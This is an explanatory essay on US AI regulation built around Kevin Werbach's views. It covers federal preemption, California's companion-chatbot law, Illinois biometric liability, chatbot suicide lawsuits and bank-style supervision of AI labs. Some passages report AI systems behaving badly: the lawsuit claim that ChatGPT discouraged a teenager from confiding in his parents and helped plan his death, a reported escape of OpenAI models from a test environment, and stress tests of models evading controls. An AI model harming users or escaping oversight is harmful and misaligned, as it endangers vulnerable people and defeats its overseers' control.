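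Congress has meanwhile moved towards bills that would replace state rules with federal ones. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported. That June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

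The pair's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan went further and proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Her party will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith and two co-authors expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control, but think the change could bring a federal standard.

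Werbach was right about the pressure for preemption and how slowly Congress would move. He did not foresee that the administration could keep opposing state laws for a year without a federal law. Threatening states with lawsuits and lost funding gave it an alternative to legislating or ceding control, although Minnesota's law shows how much that alternative depends on the courts.

### California's law on companion chatbots

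In the late 2025 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Werbach saw "some truth" in the worry that 50 complex and inconsistent sets of rules would burden innovation. But he called states "the laboratories of democracy", closer to the ground than Washington, and said they should act to protect their citizens. He rejected both 50 different laws and doing nothing, and proposed assessing each law a state had passed "on its own merits".

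The law was California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom had just signed. It covers companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend or partner would. Their operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and must tell users that the chatbot is a machine if they might reasonably think it is human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps against sexual content and remind the user to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue.

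Werbach said SB 243 "does less than it sounds like at first". He didn't list his reasons, but he stressed that it puts obligations especially on companies that knowingly serve children, and he also discussed the gap that false ages leave in COPPA. SB 243 has a similar gap. If a 15-year-old claims to be 20, or if nobody asks her age, the company may not know she is a minor, and the extra duties may never apply to her.

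COPPA protects children under 13, while SB 243 protects all minors under 18. But COPPA also covers services aimed at children, regardless of what the company knows about a user's age. A company with a companion app for a general audience could therefore reduce its duties under either law by learning as little as possible about its users' ages. Strict age checks would remove that incentive, but adults would have to prove their age too, perhaps with an identity document or a face scan. Werbach acknowledged "all kinds of complexities" in age restrictions and did not say which method he would choose.

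He still supported the law as "a stake in the ground". That seems reasonable for a first law, especially since its duties on suicide apply to users of every age. He also warned in the interview that chatbots seemed to drive a small percentage of adults into psychosis, and the law does less for those adults because several of its protections cover only minors.

### Would such laws stop innovation?

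The interviewer, Dan Loney, suggested to Werbach that more regulation means less innovation. Werbach called this a legitimate concern but said people raise it "anytime any law gets passed". He said AI companies were spending trillions of dollars because they were competing with each other and with China, and because they expected AI to be fundamental to business and the world. He doubted that the big laboratories would "shut down what they're doing" over the cost of some protections for children. He had expressed a similar doubt in his 2024 post on SB 1047.

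He is surely right about OpenAI and Google, and about a law as modest as SB 243. But supporters of preemption worry most about smaller companies. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned during the moratorium debate of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks" and its effect on new businesses. A start-up with ten employees can't spread the cost of reading 50 statutes over billions in revenue. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, has also argued for one national framework.

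Werbach knew this argument well. He had interviewed Thierer for *Adam Thierer* (2024), an episode of his podcast The Road to Accountable AI released on 3 October 2024. Werbach's description of the episode lists the protection of small developers and start-ups and the case for sectoral regulation among its topics. The moratorium Thierer supported was less extreme than the word suggests, because states could still have passed technology-neutral rules, such as a general law against fraud that also covered AI.

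That would not have saved SB 243, which singles out one kind of AI product. Defenders of state laws can answer that some harms are specific to AI, and that states can copy good remedies from each other. But the cost to a small company depends on how many laws it faces and how much they differ. Judging each law on its merits doesn't address this, because 50 sensible laws could still be too much for a start-up if each defined a companion chatbot differently.

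### Which level should decide

Werbach's balance doesn't specify which matters belong to the states and which to the federal government. Bullock partly answers this. He thinks the states' case is strongest for local matters of health, safety and welfare, and the federal case is strongest for interstate commerce and national security. Ideally, the federal government would be mainly responsible for regulating frontier AI development. But he thinks nobody can fully divide these responsibilities in advance. Congress didn't put interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity under federal regulation until 1935, decades after the first homes had power, and it left retail sales to the states. He therefore wants Congress to preempt only narrow, well-understood kinds of state law, and only to the extent that federal policy addresses the same issues. That policy can be deregulation, as in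 the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating fares and routes but still let them license pilots.

By this standard, SB 243 is an easy case for Werbach. Even supporters of preemption usually leave child protection to the states. The December 2025 order exempted child protection from the federal law that Trump wanted Congress to pass, according to JD Supra's *AI Executive Order Opens Door to Federal-State Legal Battles*. The FRONTIER Act also protects state rules for minors. Colorado's original act was a harder case because hiring and lending have local effects, but the software used for them often comes from companies that sell nationwide.

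SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models that Werbach endorsed in August 2024, is the hardest case. A catastrophe would affect people outside California, and Bullock considers such models mainly a federal matter. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it put stringent standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and he asked for a bill about high-risk uses instead, Fortune's *California governor Newsom veto AI safety bill* (2024) reported. He did not rule out state action. His veto message said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open to Future*.

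That fit poorly with what Werbach wanted from SB 1047, because he treated catastrophic risk separately from the problems of everyday uses of AI. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier models that requires transparency and protects whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act would restrict new state laws on some of the same subjects.

Trahan's floor would suit Werbach's idea of a regulatory backstop, because it would set a legal minimum for every developer and let California require more. It would do less about his other complaint, because the states could again have many different laws above the minimum. A federal ceiling would solve that problem but would also stop states from responding to new dangers while Congress was slow to act. In the interview *Can AI Companies Regulate Themselves?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 12 August 2026), Werbach explained why companies can't be left to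 regulate themselves and what governments need to do, but the journal's summary does not distinguish between state and federal government.

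## How law, lawsuits and company practice work together

Werbach laid out most of his case for a legal minimum at the November 2024 Wharton panel. He said many companies already spend money on AI governance without a law compelling them, "because they want the AI to be trusted", and because no company wants to discover that its product discriminates or that one of its users has died by suicide. But a careful company can lose business to a careless competitor. He therefore argued that the law should set a minimum for accuracy, fairness and transparency, which he called a "regulatory backstop". Technical standards and evolving good practice would supply the detail above that minimum, and companies would try to outdo each other in what Knowledge at Wharton quoted him as calling a "race to the top".

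### Why voluntary effort falls short

Some evidence suggests that customers push companies towards better governance. In February 2026, Werbach moderated a panel on industry practice at the Accountable AI Lab's conference. Sarah Bird, who runs responsible AI products at Microsoft, told the panel that corporate boards used to treat AI ethics as a distant concern, but that after ChatGPT's release they wanted two-hour briefings before any project began. Heather Domin of the IT company HCLTech found that client requirements had stayed strong whatever happened to US regulation, the Wharton School reported. Both were describing their own businesses, but the claim is plausible, because a bank that buys software from Microsoft can ask hard questions and refuse to sign.

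Most of the people AI can harm have no such power. A job applicant is not a customer of the company that made the hiring tool. A teenager who uses a companion chatbot may like the features that are bad for her. People killed in an attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model. Voluntary governance works best for people whose business a company needs, so the case for a legal minimum is strongest where the harm falls on others.

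Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies are about to release rival chatbots, and proper testing of how they respond to suicidal users would take three months. Users can see which chatbot comes out first but not the testing behind it. If only one company tests, its rival gets a three-month lead. If the law makes both test, neither gets that lead, though a foreign competitor outside the law's reach could still get ahead of them.

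On 12 September 2026 the heads of three of the biggest AI companies appeared to agree that it was time to moderate the pace of frontier development. Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week in the history of Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed this but took it with "a very big grain of salt", since the companies had mostly just charged ahead until then. Such an agreement also carries a legal risk, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust as the central legal limit on industry self-regulation. A statute that applied to every company would avoid much of this risk.

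Werbach has been vaguer about what the minimum should contain. He opposes arbitrary thresholds for accuracy and blanket rules on bias, so except for catastrophic risks, the minimum is presumably a set of duties to test the system, record the results and correct what is wrong. A company could meet these duties with a poor test, so much depends on the standards that define a good test, which companies help to write.

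### Regulatory capture

Stefano Puntoni, who moderated the 2024 panel, brought up regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control of the regulation that should restrain it. Werbach agreed that it was "a big concern". He called for "better regulatory structures that don't get captured" and wanted to remove incentives for companies to game the process. The panel account does not describe such a structure, and this gap matters because his plan leaves so much to standards and practice. A frontier laboratory can send a team of engineers to a standards committee for two years, while a start-up or a patients' group usually can't.

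Hosanagar suggested open-source AI as a remedy, since it lowers the barriers to entry. But open-source models have so many users that regulators would struggle to track how the models are used. Lawsuits offer a different kind of protection, because an agency that has grown too friendly with an industry can decline to investigate, but it can't normally stop an injured person from going to court.

### "The big pressure is liability"

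In the late 2025 interview about California's chatbot law, Dan Loney asked Werbach where regulation was heading. Werbach answered that "the big pressure is liability," not regulation. Parents of children who had died by suicide after using chatbots were already suing under general tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, and did not need a new statute. Werbach told Knowledge at Wharton that most of the companies he works with accept that they need AI governance, and that the "big club" they worry about is a lawsuit with massive damages.

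Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a similar point as a guest on Werbach's podcast. He called tort liability an inevitable and underappreciated force in AI governance, and expected it to become a bigger challenge for companies as their systems move from giving information to acting for users. That seems right, because if an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can fairly easily show what caused the loss.

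### The Illinois biometric privacy law

Werbach's main example of liability in practice is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. He told the panel it was "the most significant AI law ever passed in terms of actually influencing companies". The act, which does not mention AI, requires a company to inform people in writing and get their written consent before it collects their fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of their facial geometry.

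The act has a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under it themselves without waiting for a government agency. It sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater. In a 2019 case about a theme park that had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a plaintiff does not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

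Facebook used to scan the faces in uploaded photographs and suggest people to tag. The class action over this feature covered about 6.9 million people in Illinois. The company faced damages of $6.9 billion at $1,000 per person, or $34.5 billion at $5,000 per person. Hardly any of these users could have proved a financial loss from a photo tag, and few would have sued alone.

The $550 million that Werbach cited was the original settlement, announced in January 2020. After the judge doubted that it was enough, the parties raised it to $650 million, which he approved in February 2021. That is about $94 per class member, less than a tenth of the statutory minimum. But only about 1.6 million people filed claims, so each could expect at least $345.

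The settlement required Facebook to turn face recognition off by default and delete the face data of Illinois users who did not consent to its storage. Facebook closed the whole system that November, citing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. The lawsuit very likely influenced that decision, but the court did not order it. Werbach therefore slightly overstated the effect of the case if, as the panel account reports, he said it forced Facebook to shut the technology down.

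Fixed damages can also become excessive. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, in a case brought by an employee of the hamburger chain White Castle. A worker who scanned her finger twice a day to use a company computer, 250 days a year for five years, would have 2,500 scans, worth $2.5 million at the lower rate. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The court suggested that legislators revisit the law, and in August 2024 Illinois amended it so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company. The same worker's claim would now be worth $1,000. The change came three months before Werbach praised the law, and it left the private right of action in place.

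Texas's 2009 biometric law is similar to Illinois's, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. Texas sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2022, after the Illinois users had settled, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion. A public enforcer can evidently win more than private plaintiffs, but Texas took more than a decade to bring its case.

The Illinois law fits awkwardly with Werbach's contrast between regulation and liability because it combines them. Legislators wrote a clear duty in advance, and private lawsuits enforced it. If the users had relied on general tort law, they would have had to prove that an unseen file describing their faces had injured them. So the example supports his wider argument, that law and lawsuits depend on each other, better than it supports his claim that regulation exerts less pressure than liability.

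### The chatbot suicide cases

Most families suing chatbot companies have no such statute to rely on. In a negligence claim, they must show that the company owed the user a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused the death. They can also argue that the chatbot was a defective product, which raises the question of whether conversational software is a product.

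Megan Garcia brought one of the first of these suits in October 2024, against Character.AI and Google, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit go ahead. For some of the claims, she treated the app as a product, and she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

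Proving causation is the hardest part for the families. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide, and a company can usually point to other causes. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died, saying ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI answered that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, and suits by Florida and eight other states, according to Tech Policy Press.

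The suits affected company practice before any of them reached a verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raine complaint, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Legislators and the Federal Trade Commission were pressing the companies at the same time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Still, they are roughly what you would expect from Werbach's argument.

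Plaintiffs in other areas may fare worse. Sharma (2025), who wants AI engineers to be licensed, argues that people suing technology companies have had little success in court. Two families with similar losses can also receive very different sums, depending on the state, the jury and whether they can find a lawyer willing to take the case. A confidential settlement compensates the family, but other companies can't learn from it what they should have done. A rejected loan applicant who has lost a few hundred dollars will rarely sue unless a statute like the Illinois one makes her claim worth bringing.

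### Supervising AI companies like banks

Lawsuits do little about a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone, and a fixed rule may not cover what makes it dangerous. Supervision is meant to address both problems. Officials examine a company on an ongoing basis and press it to manage its risks, as bank examiners do.

Werbach's interest in borrowing from financial regulation predates the current debate. He and his Wharton colleague David Zaring published *Systemically Important Technology* in the *Texas Law Review* in 2023, and his CV lists a blog post with the same title from May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. The title adapts a term from finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let regulators designate financial companies as systemically important if their failure could endanger the wider economy, and put those companies under stricter Federal Reserve supervision.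 An AI equivalent might be a model used by thousands of banks, hospitals and airlines, so that one fault would affect them all at once.

Werbach's project with Peter Conti-Brown, *Supervising Risk: A New Deal for Artificial Intelligence*, was still a work in progress in that CV. Conti-Brown discussed the subject without Werbach on 19 August 2026, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* According to the journal's summary, he thinks oversight and stress tests like those banks face could help contain the dangers as AI companies grow more powerful. A bank stress test estimates whether a bank would have enough capital left after a hypothetical recession. An AI version might test whether a company's safeguards would hold if skilled criminals attacked them or a model tried to evade its controls, though AI has no common unit like capital for measuring the result.

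In their historical study *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (2025), Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe supervision as a way for government and banks to share the management of risk. Bankers are the first to manage it, while the government keeps control of the residual risk because it has, in effect, guaranteed the financial system. Supervisors check compliance, but they also use discretion within deliberately broad rules.

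The guarantee is the biggest difference between banking and AI. The US government insures bank deposits and lends to banks in trouble, and its agencies can threaten to withhold such benefits from a reckless bank. It has no similar leverage over most AI companies, although the public would still bear much of the losses from a catastrophe. An AI supervisor would therefore need legal powers of its own, including some mild ones, because an official who could only ban a model would probably hesitate to do so. In the 19th century, the federal bank supervisor could close a bank that broke the law but often chose not to, because closing it would have reduced lending. Congress did not let the agencies order a bank to stop unsafe practices until 1966.

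That history comes from *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) by Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor. The paper is also the most serious warning against copying the banking model. It starts with the failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic in spring 2023. Almost everyone blamed the supervisors, but nobody could say precisely what they should have done, because Congress has never specified how safe banks should be. The shortcomings had continued for several years, under agency heads appointed by both parties.

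Tarullo thinks such failures may recur even under leaders who believe in strong supervision. Banks need supervisors because they are opaque, but that opacity also makes it hard for an agency's leaders to tell whether its examiners are doing a good job, so the leaders standardise the work. Examiners then have less reason to use the judgment that justified supervision, and banks get more paperwork. He suspects that AI may eventually be the best remedy.

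All of this could apply to AI laboratories, whose models are at least as opaque as a bank's balance sheet and change faster. Few people outside the industry have the expertise to examine them. The lack of a standard may be an even bigger problem. Bank supervisors can refer to detailed capital rules that reflect a decision about how much risk to accept, but an American AI supervisor would have almost nothing comparable. Tarullo notes, however, that before banking had such rules, supervisory policy in practice determined how much risk was acceptable. Supervision can therefore come before detailed rules, but unelected examiners would then be making very large decisions about AI.

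Capture is a particular danger here because examiners may spend years with one company and hope to work there later. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separately argues for permanent teams of supervisors. It treats capture as the main problem and draws on finance and nuclear power for ways to manage it. Werbach's call for structures that resist capture would apply fully to the model he is studying with Conti-Brown.

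### An industry watchdog

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering another idea from finance, an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Lawfare published a proposal for the same arrangement in AI, on the grounds that it would bind all competitors at once and draw on their expertise.

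In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the Roosevelt Institute, accepts such bodies as one piece of AI regulation but never the whole. He fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Tom Wheeler, who once chaired Werbach's old agency, the FCC, also finds industry self-regulation insufficient. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he wants laboratories to make decisions in the public interest. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published the opposite worry. It argues that in finance, authority gradually moved from the private bodies to the federal agency, and the government increasingly determined the rules. Both dangers are real, and which one prevails probably depends on how much power the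 statute gives the agency from the start.

### Werbach's statements in 2026

Three weeks after the news about the watchdog, Werbach said in his August interview that AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves. This matches his 2024 argument for a backstop and is compatible with his remark about liability, since lawsuits also put outside pressure on companies. Knowledge at Wharton's summary doesn't indicate whether he would accept an AI equivalent of FINRA backed by a strong agency.

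By the time of Werbach's October interview on AI safety, there were new reasons for urgency, including the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July. The evidence suggests that his emphasis has changed, but there is no sign that he has revised his estimate of the threat from superintelligence, which he called remote in 2024. Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the interview does not mention superintelligence, and he has wanted limits on other catastrophic risks since 2024.
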